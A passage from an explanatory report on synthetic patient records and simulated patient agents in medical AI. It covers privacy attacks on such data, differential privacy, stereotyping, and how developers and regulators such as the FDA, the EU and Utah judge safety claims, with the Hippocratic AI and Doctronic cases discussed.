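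The researchers measured each attack by its AUC, the chance that the attack scores a patient who was in the training data higher than one who was not. Guessing gives 0.5. For summaries that differed most from the rest, the best attack reached 0.64. For patients with at least eight of the conditions labelled in the data, it reached 0.77 and found 28% of those in the training data, while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the others. Both results required access to the generator. An attacker with only the released text reached 0.55 and 0.62, respectively.

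Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 such patients, of whom 100 were in the training data. The best attack would correctly flag 28 of them and wrongly flag up to 45 of the other 900. About 38% of the flagged patients would have been in the data, compared with 10% if the attacker picked at random. The attacker would still be far from certain about any flagged patient, but would learn more than a hospital would want to reveal.

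The lower scores may be partly due to luck, because the researchers picked the best of the 32 measures after seeing the results. With about 50 targets in the data and 50 outside it, chance typically moves an AUC about 0.06 away from 0.5, so the best of 32 useless measures could easily reach 0.6, though luck is unlikely to explain a score of 0.77.

An attacker does not always need a patient's full record. When Knolle and colleagues attacked diagnostic models trained on emergency records, some patients remained highly exposed to an attacker who had only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. This partly answers another objection, that the attacker must already have the patient's discharge summary and therefore knows most of what there is to learn. The finding may not apply to synthetic text, which gives an attacker different evidence.

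Some synthetic data has resisted attack. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* tested tables of clinical data rather than text and found that membership attacks did no better than guessing, scoring between 0.496 and 0.502 across four diseases and two kinds of generator. But average scores can hide the risk to individual patients. Knolle and colleagues found near-perfect attacks on a few patients in data sets where the overall score was close to chance.

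### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a generator produces. A generator M has this property if, for any two data sets x and x′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, and ε sets the strength of the protection. If both were 0, every output would be equally likely with or without the patient's record, and an attacker could learn nothing about whether the record was included. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 73% sure that the record was included. With ε = 4, that limit rises to 98%.

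Actual attacks fall well short of these limits. In Sun and colleagues' 2026 audit, the best attacks on text from the fine-tuned generators scored between 0.52 and 0.65 with ε between 0.5 and 4, and some of their success may again have been luck. The guarantee also usually covers a single record, so a patient who contributed several has less protection. At ε = 1, Knolle and colleagues found that some patients' exposure exceeded the limit for one record.

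The usual method limits how far each record can change the model during training and then adds random noise. This makes the synthetic text less useful. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text*, Sun, Zahid and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on synthetic text and tested them on real text. One task was to recognize obesity and related diseases in discharge summaries, and another to detect drug side effects in social media posts. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number out of 100.

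| What the classifiers trained on | Discharge summaries | Posts about side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 73.1 | 80.7 |
| Synthetic text without a privacy guarantee | 54.9 | 69.5 |
| Synthetic text, ε = 4 | 53.2 | 41.6 |
| Synthetic text, ε = 1 | 53.7 | 40.8 |
| Nothing (always guessing the commonest answer) | 53.2 | 41.8 |

The privacy guarantee removed nearly all the value of the synthetic posts. The synthetic discharge summaries had little value to lose, because the generator had already lost most of the useful information. There were only 620 real summaries, and one person's influence is harder to hide in a small group, so a larger hospital data set might do better. The method also matters. A second generator, which used noisy statistics about the real posts to steer a prompted language model, still scored 62.1 on the posts at ε = 4.

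Rewriting the records is a less demanding compromise. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.5 replace any detail rare enough to identify a patient with a plausible alternative. This leaked much less than plain paraphrasing and preserved more of the data's value than differential privacy, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. The test also favors the method, because an invented drug name is the kind of rare detail the model was told to replace. A patient might still be recognizable from an unusual combination of common details.

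Rewriting a patient record can make it medically inconsistent, as one of the paper's examples shows. The original patient has high blood pressure and tooth decay and takes Mabsartinib. The rewritten patient has the same two problems but takes imatinib, a real cancer drug, though the record mentions no cancer. WHO calls false links like this between characteristics "intersectional hallucinations" and notes that synthetic data without any would mirror the originals. A mismatched drug does no harm in a test of whether hospital software can load a file, but a doctor agent could learn the false link from it.

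### Consent and ethics review

Nature reported in September 2025 that some universities and research institutions waive ethics review for studies that use synthetic data in place of human data. At Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis, software from MDClone makes synthetic copies of real patients' data. Researchers there say they do not need an ethics board's approval for each new study (Healthcare Innovation, *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data*).

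The argument for waiving ethics review is that ethics boards protect the rights, safety, dignity and well-being of participants, and a study of synthetic records has no participants. Review also takes time that researchers could spend on work that helps patients.

However, the source records came from real people. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* (the planned European Health Data Space) points out that many of them may not have agreed to the generation of synthetic data, or to its commercial use or transfer abroad. WHO warns that a company could use a synthetic copy to share data that it could not lawfully or ethically share in the original form. A study of synthetic records can also reach a false conclusion about a real group, and its members bear the consequences whether or not they took part.

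The law does not settle when synthetic health data counts as personal data or requires consent. PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data in health-related research* explains that Britain's medicines regulator commissioned a 2023 report on whether such data can remain "personal data", which data protection law covers. According to WHO, the law may not require consent if the synthetic data is truly anonymous. But recordings of voices and faces may be impossible to anonymize fully, and some countries may require consent or another legal basis before anyone uses personal data to build the generator.

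Two studies suggest that it is sensible to base the need for ethics review on whether synthetic data derives from patient records. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* used synthetic discharge letters that were modified versions of clinical letters. The ethics committee of Ghent University Hospital approved the plan for making and using them, and the researchers also consulted the hospital's data protection officer. *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction*, a study of searching clinical documents, states that it needed no board approval. It used public data and notes written by a language model without any patient's record.

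By that standard, a patient agent based on an encyclopedia article needs little review, while one based on a hospital record needs more. A board could examine the generator once and let researchers use its output without a new application each time. The approval should still cover specific uses, so that a hospital could not later sell approved teaching material as training data. Each new release would also need its own privacy test, because Sun and colleagues found in a 2026 audit that the most exposed records differed from one release to the next.

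### How a stereotype gets from the persona into the result

A patient agent can protect every individual's privacy and still misrepresent the group it represents. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 preprint that looked for stereotypes in simulated patients seeking pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medicine that prevents HIV infection. The researchers combined six demographic factors in 216 ways and ran 4,320 conversations with fixed questions.

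Anal sex appeared in 100% of the gay men's cases, 83% of the bisexual men's and 3% of the heterosexual men's. Some gay men never have anal sex, so the 100% figure cannot be accurate for any real population. The six factors together explained 32% of the variation in sexual risk.

Stereotypes entered both when the model wrote the case and when it improvised answers in conversation. They could also cancel out, as when the model wrote women as heavier drinkers in the cases but played them as lighter drinkers in conversation. An educator who checked only the conversations would have missed both errors, and either could reappear if the school switched to cases written by people.

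The rates above can make a prejudiced doctor agent score better in a simulation than it would in a real clinic. Suppose the agent asks about anal sex only when a man says he is gay. Among 100 gay and 100 heterosexual simulated men with those rates, it would identify 100 of the 103 who have this risk factor, or 97%. If 80 of 100 gay men and 20 of 100 heterosexual men in a real clinic had it, the same agent would identify 80 of those 100 and miss all 20 heterosexual men who have it.

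A medical student who practises on these patients learns the same lesson, because asking them about orientation works as well as asking about behaviour. This matters because PrEP already fails to reach many people who need it, with significant disparities between Black and White people in the United States (Bunting, Feinstein and colleagues, 2022, *Assumptions about patients seeking PrEP*).

The audit covered a single medical scenario, but other studies have found similar exaggeration. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in language models' answers. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) had four models answer mental-health questionnaires as people with 120 different identities. Their depression scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high, on a scale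 with a maximum of 24, in every demographic group that the researchers could compare with US survey data.

More reasoning does not necessarily prevent stereotyping in synthetic patients. Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine* reports that when DeepSeek-R1 chose demographics for invented patients, its written reasoning included links between diseases and groups but no figures on how common the diseases were.

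Removing every demographic difference would also be wrong, since some diseases are more common in some groups. A better method is to take each group's disease rates from surveys or records, write the cases to match them, and then check separately whether the model changes the rates in conversation.

### Simulating a dialect

Leaving a group out can be as harmful as stereotyping it. If every simulated patient speaks standard English, the simulations can't show whether a medical chatbot understands patients who don't. *Enhancing Patient-Physician Communication* (Lee, Chang and Yang, 2025) describes a study in which older Black adults had to change how they spoke before a voice assistant would understand their health questions.

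Lee and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 could play patients who speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took six cases from the US licensing exam, removed the patients' ethnicity and gave the models four kinds of instruction:

- the medical case alone
- the case with a request to speak the way many African Americans do
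- the case with a list of AAVE features
- the case with both the request and the list

Each model produced 36 answers for each version. An African American nurse with more than ten years' experience helped compile the features and checked their authenticity. Two language researchers then marked where the features appeared.

When a prompt simply asks a model to talk like a Black patient, any stereotype it uses stays hidden inside the model. Listing the features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to include lets other people see the choices and object to them. But counting those features cannot show that the speech is authentic, because a model that put one in every phrase would score highly and might sound like a parody. AAVE speakers could judge authenticity better, and they could also check whether the patient's medical story changed along with the dialect.

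### When invented cases pass for real ones

A synthetic case is easy to recognize while it stays with the team that made it. The document-search study put model-written notes into the same project as real case reports and transcriptions. The paper stated clearly which were which, but someone who later copied the files without it might not know. Hospitals could also lose track of synthetic text. In Beijing, AI assistants that first learned from simulated patients now draft real patients' records. If a doctor overlooks a mistaken phrase that an assistant picked up in simulation, the phrase becomes part of a real record, and another team may later train on it.

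Generated text loses information even in a single round of copying, as the classifier scores for discharge summaries showed. The same 2025 study also measured how closely summaries matched the overall range of the real ones, with 1 as a perfect match. Real summaries scored 0.99, and synthetic ones made without a privacy guarantee scored 0.42. Producing more copies does not restore what was lost. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on five different rewrites of each record, it did no better than a model trained on one rewrite five times.

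Repeated rounds make the loss worse, and rare cases go first. Suppose that one of a hospital's 100 heart attack records describes a patient without chest pain. A perfectly unbiased generator writes 100 new records, each with a 1% chance of lacking chest pain. The chance that none of them does is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. If a second generator learns only from those 100 records and writes 100 more, the chance that such patients have disappeared rises to 53%, and after five rounds it is about 73%. Once they have disappeared, no later generator can bring them back. Keeping the original records in every round's training data would prevent this, but only if someone can still tell which records are original.

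Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard warn that overusing synthetic data could speed up this kind of degradation in medical AI. They call unjustified confidence in models trained on such data "synthetic trust", and they want both clinicians and automated stress tests to check the data against real medicine.

WHO recommends clear labels on synthetic data, especially in open data sets. It also recommends that researchers disclose where the data came from, how they used it, and any known biases, false associations or privacy risks. WHO accepts that governments may need more evidence before they decide what researchers must disclose. A label in each record would be more reliable than a statement in the paper, because records can be shared without the paper.

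### Who answers for a decision based on invented patients

Suppose the team that built a doctor agent's simulated patients left out women whose heart attacks cause nausea, and the agent sends home a woman with that symptom who is having a heart attack. The agent's developer did not check for the gap, the hospital bought the system, and a doctor accepted its advice. Each can blame another, and the simulated patients cannot be held responsible. Medical journals similarly reject AI systems as authors because authors must take responsibility for their work, which an AI system cannot do.

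The fairest rule is to hold people responsible for a fault to the extent that they could have found it. The developer could have compared the simulated patients with real records, and the hospital could have asked for the results. A doctor who sees only a confidently worded suggestion is unlikely to know that the agent's simulated cases included no similar patient. Requiring doctors to approve every decision, as the Beijing hospitals do, is a useful safeguard, but it does not justify blaming them alone.

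It would also help if someone outside the company examined the evidence before patients depended on it. WHO notes that companies may classify testing an algorithm as product development and never submit it to an ethics committee. Even if they submit it, the committee may decide it is outside its remit.

Some patients face more risk than others. Those missing from the data are more likely to get bad advice, as the woman in the example did, and those who are present but unusual may have less privacy. Knolle and colleagues examined the 1% of records most exposed to attack in a MIMIC emergency database. Records of Black patients were 31% more common in this group than in the whole database, and records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common. These attacks were on diagnostic models, and nobody yet knows whether synthetic text exposes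 the same groups.

Privacy protection can remove unusual patients from synthetic data. If one person's record can barely affect a generator, the generator can learn almost nothing about a disease that only that person has. Collecting data from more people with the disease avoids this problem, because the generator no longer has to learn about it from a single record. WHO recommends working with under-represented communities to collect this data, instead of filling the gaps only with synthetic records.

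## How developers and regulators argue that such systems are safe

A developer that wants to release a medical AI has to persuade hospitals, regulators or patients that it is safe enough. Simulated consultations can support part of that argument, but applying their results to real patients takes further assumptions that only data from people can test. Device regulators have experience judging simulations, although they wrote their main rules for models based on physics. Developers' own safety claims vary in strength. One benchmark's creators call it a screening step, while one company reports 99.9% safety for its system.

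### A safety case for a triage agent

A safety case consists of a claim that a system is safe for a particular use, the evidence for that claim, and an argument that connects the two. In the following invented example, a company wants to release a triage agent, which asks people about their symptoms and recommends what care they need and how soon.

- **Claim:** when a user has an emergency, the agent fails to recommend emergency care less than 1% of the time.
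- **Evidence:** in 10,000 simulated emergencies, the judge model recorded no misses.
- **Argument:** the simulated consultations are similar enough to real ones for the result to carry over.

The argument depends on four assumptions:

1. **Case mix:** the simulated emergencies cover the kinds that real users have, in roughly the right proportions.
2. **Disclosure:** real patients reveal the important symptoms as readily as the patient agents do.
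3. **Reference answers:** the people who wrote the vignettes correctly decided which ones were emergencies.
4. **Judge model:** it recognizes a miss when one occurs.

A fifth assumption, that users act on the advice, is not part of the claim as worded, but nobody is safer unless it holds.

Small failures of these assumptions add up. Suppose that 10,000 real people with emergencies use the agent.

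| Assumption | How it fails in this example | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | 500 people have unusual symptoms that no simulated patient had, and the agent misses a fifth of them | 100 |
| Disclosure | 400 others leave out the most important symptom, and the agent misses a quarter of them | 100 |
| Reference answers | 50 others have a condition that the vignette writers wrongly classed as routine, and the agent makes the same mistake | 50 |
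| Judge model | The agent tells 50 others to "get checked soon", which the judge model accepts as emergency advice | 50 |
| Total | | 300 |

The agent misses 3% of real emergencies, three times the claimed maximum, despite a perfect score in simulation. Out of 10,000 people with emergencies, 9,700 get the right advice, but if a tenth of them then stay at home, another 970 go without emergency care. This is a serious concern because Bean and colleagues found that people often choose the wrong level of care even after consulting a chatbot.

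### The difference that more simulation cannot measure

The problem can be written as

r = s + d

where r is the rate of missed emergencies among real patients, s is the rate that the judge model would record in simulation, and d is the difference between them. By the same calculation as for the Boston clinic, 10,000 clean runs put s below about 0.03%. They give no information about d, which is 3 percentage points in the example. A million clean runs would lower the limit on s to 0.0003% and leave d at 3 points.

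The agent could also do better in real use than in simulation if the simulated patients were more confused and secretive than real ones. The company cannot tell whether the simulation overstates or understates the agent's performance without data from people.

The most direct way to measure d is to collect paired results from real patients and from patient agents based on the same cases. Suppose the company follows 300 real emergencies and finds three misses, while the matching patient agents produce none. The best estimate of d is then 1 percentage point. The 95% upper limit on the real miss rate is about 2.6%, which is too high to support the company's claim. With no misses among the 300 real emergencies, the limit would be just under 1%.

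If one user in 100 has an emergency, the company needs to study 30,000 users to find 300 emergencies. It also has to follow up the users the agent did not send to hospital, because any missed emergencies are among them.

A company with that much real data could estimate r without the simulation. Pairing helps later, when the company updates the agent. If a larger study had put d below 0.8 points and the new version also passed 10,000 simulated emergencies, the real rate would probably be below about 0.83%. But this assumes d stays the same, and it might not if the new version asks different questions, because that could change what patients disclose.

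### How device regulators judge a simulation

Engineers have faced a similar problem with physical devices. A company developing a blood pump can calculate how blood will flow through it to predict whether it will damage blood cells or cause clots. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) sets out how to judge such calculations in its V&V 40 standard, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a similar approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

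The two Vs stand for verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks its predictions against real measurements, such as the damage to blood in a laboratory test of the pump.

The developer first has to state the context of use, meaning the specific question and decision for which the model's output will count as evidence, because a model can't be shown to be good enough in general. The amount of proof required depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. CMAC, a British research centre for medicines manufacturing, recommends assessing risk by the same two factors.

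For the triage agent, the framework might work like this.

| Decision based on the simulation | Reliance on the simulation | Harm if the decision is wrong | Suitable proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which faults engineers investigate first | Low, because they read the transcripts | Wasted time | Plausible patient agents |
| Which of two versions enters a supervised trial | Moderate, because the trial tests the choice | A worse version reaches patients, but clinicians can step in | Evidence that simulation ranks versions as real use does |
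| Whether the public can use the agent unsupervised | Total | Deaths from missed emergencies | Paired data from people, including many emergencies |

A developer that cannot get the proof it needs can choose a less demanding context of use, as slides from the US National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB) suggest. The triage company could use its 10,000 runs to justify a supervised trial instead of a public release.

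Even developers of conventional models often don't clearly explain why a model is credible for its context of use, according to an FDA complaint quoted in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Lenz, 2022).

### Where the physics rules stop fitting

The FDA's guidance applies to models based on physics or other known mechanisms. It does not cover standalone machine-learning or AI models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. A developer can apply the guidance's framework to patient agents but cannot cite it as an endorsement of them.

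The framework's basic principles still apply to patient agents, which need a stated context of use and stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater. Verification confirms that a program does what its designers intended. *VeriSim* does roughly this when it checks that a simulated patient's replies match the medical record, and so do most physician ratings of whether an agent fits its persona. Validation requires a comparison with what real patients do, and far fewer studies have made one.

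Extending a validated result to new conditions is the harder problem. Blood obeys the same laws of motion at every pump speed, so an engineer who has checked a flow model at two speeds has some reason to trust it at a speed between them. No such law connects a language model's portrayal of chest pain with its portrayal of a stroke, so a developer needs evidence for each important group of patients and symptoms.

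Engineers can also estimate some of a flow model's numerical error by repeating the calculation on a finer grid. Repeating a simulated consultation gives a more precise estimate of how the patient agent behaves, but it does not make the agent more like a real patient. If the supplier updates the language model behind the agent, the earlier validation may no longer apply.

### Discharge education as a screening test

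Two related benchmarks test whether language models can explain discharge instructions. *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had 18 models explain them to patient agents based on 49 hospital notes. GPT-4o-mini played the patients, who then took a ten-question multiple-choice exam.

The patient agents answered 84.89% of questions correctly after talking to GPT-5-mini, the best educator. They still answered 52.87% correctly after talking to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model that scored 1.47 for language quality, compared with over 4 for the best models. GPT-4o-mini, which played the patients, probably got many of the answers from its training or by guessing, so the exam partly measured the patient agents' own ability.

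*DischargeBench* (2026), which shares several researchers with the earlier project, reduces this problem. It covers 320 cases and tests the patient agent with open questions. Before the questions, the program removes the diagnosis, treatments and medical history from the agent's instructions, so the agent has to rely mainly on what the educator told it.

The patient agent can refer to the full conversation when it answers the test questions, whereas real patients have to remember what they heard. Yao and colleagues cite research finding that 40% to 80% of patients forget or misunderstand discharge information soon afterwards.

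GPT-5.5 did best of the eight models in *DischargeBench*, but it covered only 70% of the required topics, and its patients scored 0.72 out of 1 for comprehension. With distrustful patients, comprehension fell to 0.53. The topic score is low partly because the checklist counts procedures as a required topic even for patients who had none.

The safety results look much better. The judge model split the educator's speech into individual claims and rated only about 1 in 10,000 of GPT-5.5's claims as unsafe advice. But if a typical conversation contained 100 claims, about 1% of conversations would include unsafe advice. The true rate may be lower, because in a check against physicians' judgments, the judge model flagged harmless claims more often than it missed harmful ones, though that check covered only 80 claims.

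*DischargeBench* describes its test as a screening step before human evaluation and says that a good score is not evidence that a model is ready to educate patients. The researchers have not yet compared its scores with real discharge conversations. The test also excludes patients with psychiatric or cognitive conditions, many of whom need especially clear instructions.

Even this modest claim assumes that a model which fails with patient agents would also do badly with people. If that assumption is wrong, developers may reject a useful system. But that mistake would not expose patients to unsafe advice, so this context of use requires less proof than a decision to release the system would.

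### Hippocratic AI's test calls

Hippocratic AI makes voice agents that phone patients about matters such as test results, chronic illness and preparation for procedures. The company trained an early version partly on conversations between nurses and patient actors. According to *Polaris* (2024), the actors were given fictional medical histories and told to cause difficulties, for example by mispronouncing medicines or giving a blood sugar reading when asked for their blood pressure.

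The company tests the agent by having clinicians play patients on the phone. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 500,000 such calls by over 7,000 licensed clinicians. The clinicians flag anything unsafe, the company's nurses review the flags, and physicians decide the difficult cases.

This is a serious testing programme, with human callers who speak aloud, interrupt and know enough medicine to notice errors. The agent's tasks are also less risky than diagnosis.

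The company's figures are harder to use as evidence, because they differ between documents and even within one.

| | Company's 2025 account | Company's 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the main validation study | 307,038 | 306,965 |
| Clinicians in that study | 6,234 | 6,527 |
| Correct advice, Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 93.23% |
| Correct advice, last version in that study | 99.38% | 99.58% in the text, 99.38% in a table for Polaris 3.0 |

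The first column comes from *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025). The differences do not change the overall trend, but a regulator would need to know which calls and which version of the agent produced each figure.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that the final version gave no advice that risked severe harm. The margin of error for their 99.58% figure, about 0.05 percentage points either way, implies that roughly 64,000 of the calls tested that version. No such advice in 64,000 calls would put its rate below about 0.005%, but only for calls with clinicians.

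Real patients could be easier or harder for the agent than the clinicians who play them in test calls. Clinicians know the names of medicines and describe symptoms precisely, which should help the agent, but they may also try to make it fail. They can flag only the mistakes they notice. By the company's figures, human clinicians give correct advice 81.16% of the time on equivalent tasks, so a single clinician on a call may well miss some errors. The company now advertises more than 725,000 test calls in *Built For Trust*. More calls of the same kind reduce the uncertainty about s, but not about d.

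The company's strongest claim is that its newer Polaris 4 achieved a safety score of 99.9% over more than 10 million calls. These calls are better evidence because the callers are real patients. A 0.1% error rate would still mean about 10,000 calls with errors, all of which the company classes as harmless. The reported 0.00% rate of severe harm is rounded, so the true rate could be just under 0.005%, or almost 500 calls.

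Reviewers of a call also cannot tell what the patient did afterwards. A patient might agree to take one tablet and then take two. To measure d, the company could have the same independent reviewers score test calls and live calls handled by the same version of the system, publish both error rates, and follow up a random sample of patients.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that extensive testing before release can ensure safety. Their test calls support the narrower conclusion that the agent rarely gave advice clinicians recognized as dangerous.

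### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, a US company, argues for its system with a pilot in Utah that relies on supervised use by real patients instead of simulated ones. The pilot's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

The AI can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a new medicine or change a treatment. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system then checks pharmacy records and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It sends complicated cases to a physician.

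Supervision decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

As evidence, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations in which its AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. Deseret News (2026) repeated the company's 99% figure when the pilot began. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task, or in V&V 40's terms a different context of use, from deciding whether someone should continue a heart medicine. Agreement between the AI and a clinician also does not prove that either was right.

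The pilot can produce more relevant evidence, though its early phases are small. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If they found none in all 1,250, the upper limit would be about 0.24%. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no thresholds for moving to the next phase.

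Rare errors could easily escape notice in phase 3. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in ten of them. A random 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of those ten, and a 10% sample about a 65% chance. A judge model also reviews every conversation, but it may miss the same problems that the AI does.

Physicians can miss errors too if they have only the information the AI collected. Patients cannot report kidney failure they do not know about, and a pharmacy record will not show it. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah office acknowledges that such records lack laboratory results and doctors' notes, which are especially useful for managing chronic disease. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical record or see a clinician by video, but makes neither compulsory.

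The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list of about 190 medicines and adding checks for others, such as blood thinners. It asked for the removal of a clause in Doctronic's terms of service saying that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter urging the state to suspend its AI prescription pilot. The regulators refused the next day because the pilot was still in phase 1 and a physician approved every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good answer about the risk at the time, but it does not settle whether phase 3 will be safe. In July, the board still wanted the pilot stopped, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026).

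### Rules in the United States, the EU and the UK

Regulators in all three places can consider simulated evidence, but none appears to have a standard for deciding when patient agents can replace people in a test.

In the United States, the FDA regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. Purely administrative software is usually exempt. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports medical decisions, but only if it is for health professionals who can check the basis of its advice, so a triage agent for patients would not qualify. The FDA asks for more evidence for riskier devices, and it can accept simulation as part of that evidence.

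States control who may practise medicine and prescribe. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements for Doctronic, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A patient-facing system can therefore reach the public under a state agreement without the FDA first reviewing the evidence.

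The EU's Medical Device Regulation places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a higher risk class if a wrong decision could cause death or serious harm. Manufacturers can submit results from simulated use, but they normally also need clinical data from using the device, or an equivalent one, with people. Tests on simulated patients alone would therefore rarely be enough evidence for a triage agent.

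The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including testing against measures and thresholds that the developer sets in advance. Utah's agreement has no such thresholds. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The existing device rules apply in the meantime.

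In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under separate device rules, which also require a clinical evaluation. The National Health Service in England also requires suppliers of health software to produce a clinical safety case, in which they list the hazards, explain how they have reduced them and justify the remaining risk. Simulated consultations can help identify hazards and test safeguards, but suppliers still have to explain why the results should apply to patients.

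### Staged release or trials first

Supporters of staged release argue that no simulation can reveal everything real patients will do, so developers should let a few patients use the system under close supervision. Utah's regulators can change or cancel the pilot if problems appear. The state's AI office accepts that nobody can yet say with confidence how safe AI renewals are in real use, partly because nobody knows what kinds of people will choose the service, and it presents the pilot as a way to find out.

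Delay can also harm patients. The office cites estimates that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. The second figure covers every reason for not taking medicine, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. The office also notes that pharmacists and busy clinics already renew prescriptions with limited information, but it concedes that the comparison is incomplete because a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them in person.

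Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the Oxford trial want real-world testing before deployment, as with new medicines. A trial would add a comparison group, which Utah's phases and the Boston study both lack. Without one, if 2% of Doctronic's patients went to hospital within three months of a renewal, nobody could tell whether the AI had raised or lowered that rate. Volunteers for a new AI service may also be younger or healthier than other patients, and random assignment would correct for this within the trial.

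A trial with 2,000 patients would probably miss a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, so developers would still need to monitor the system after release. A trial of one version may also provide little evidence about the version that replaces it a few months later.

The two approaches can be combined. Utah could randomly assign eligible volunteers to AI or ordinary renewal during the supervised phases and compare their health afterwards. It would then reduce supervision only if the results met a threshold set in advance. If that threshold were fewer than one serious error per 1,000 patients, the state would need about 3,000 patients without a serious error. The current agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for 1,250 patients, less than half that number.

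The order matters more for the triage agent because a patient with a missed heart attack may die before anyone reads the transcript, whereas a physician who reviews a mistaken renewal the next day can often still correct it. A clinician would need to watch the agent's first sessions with real users live, as in the Boston study, and the trial would have to include enough emergencies to test the claim.
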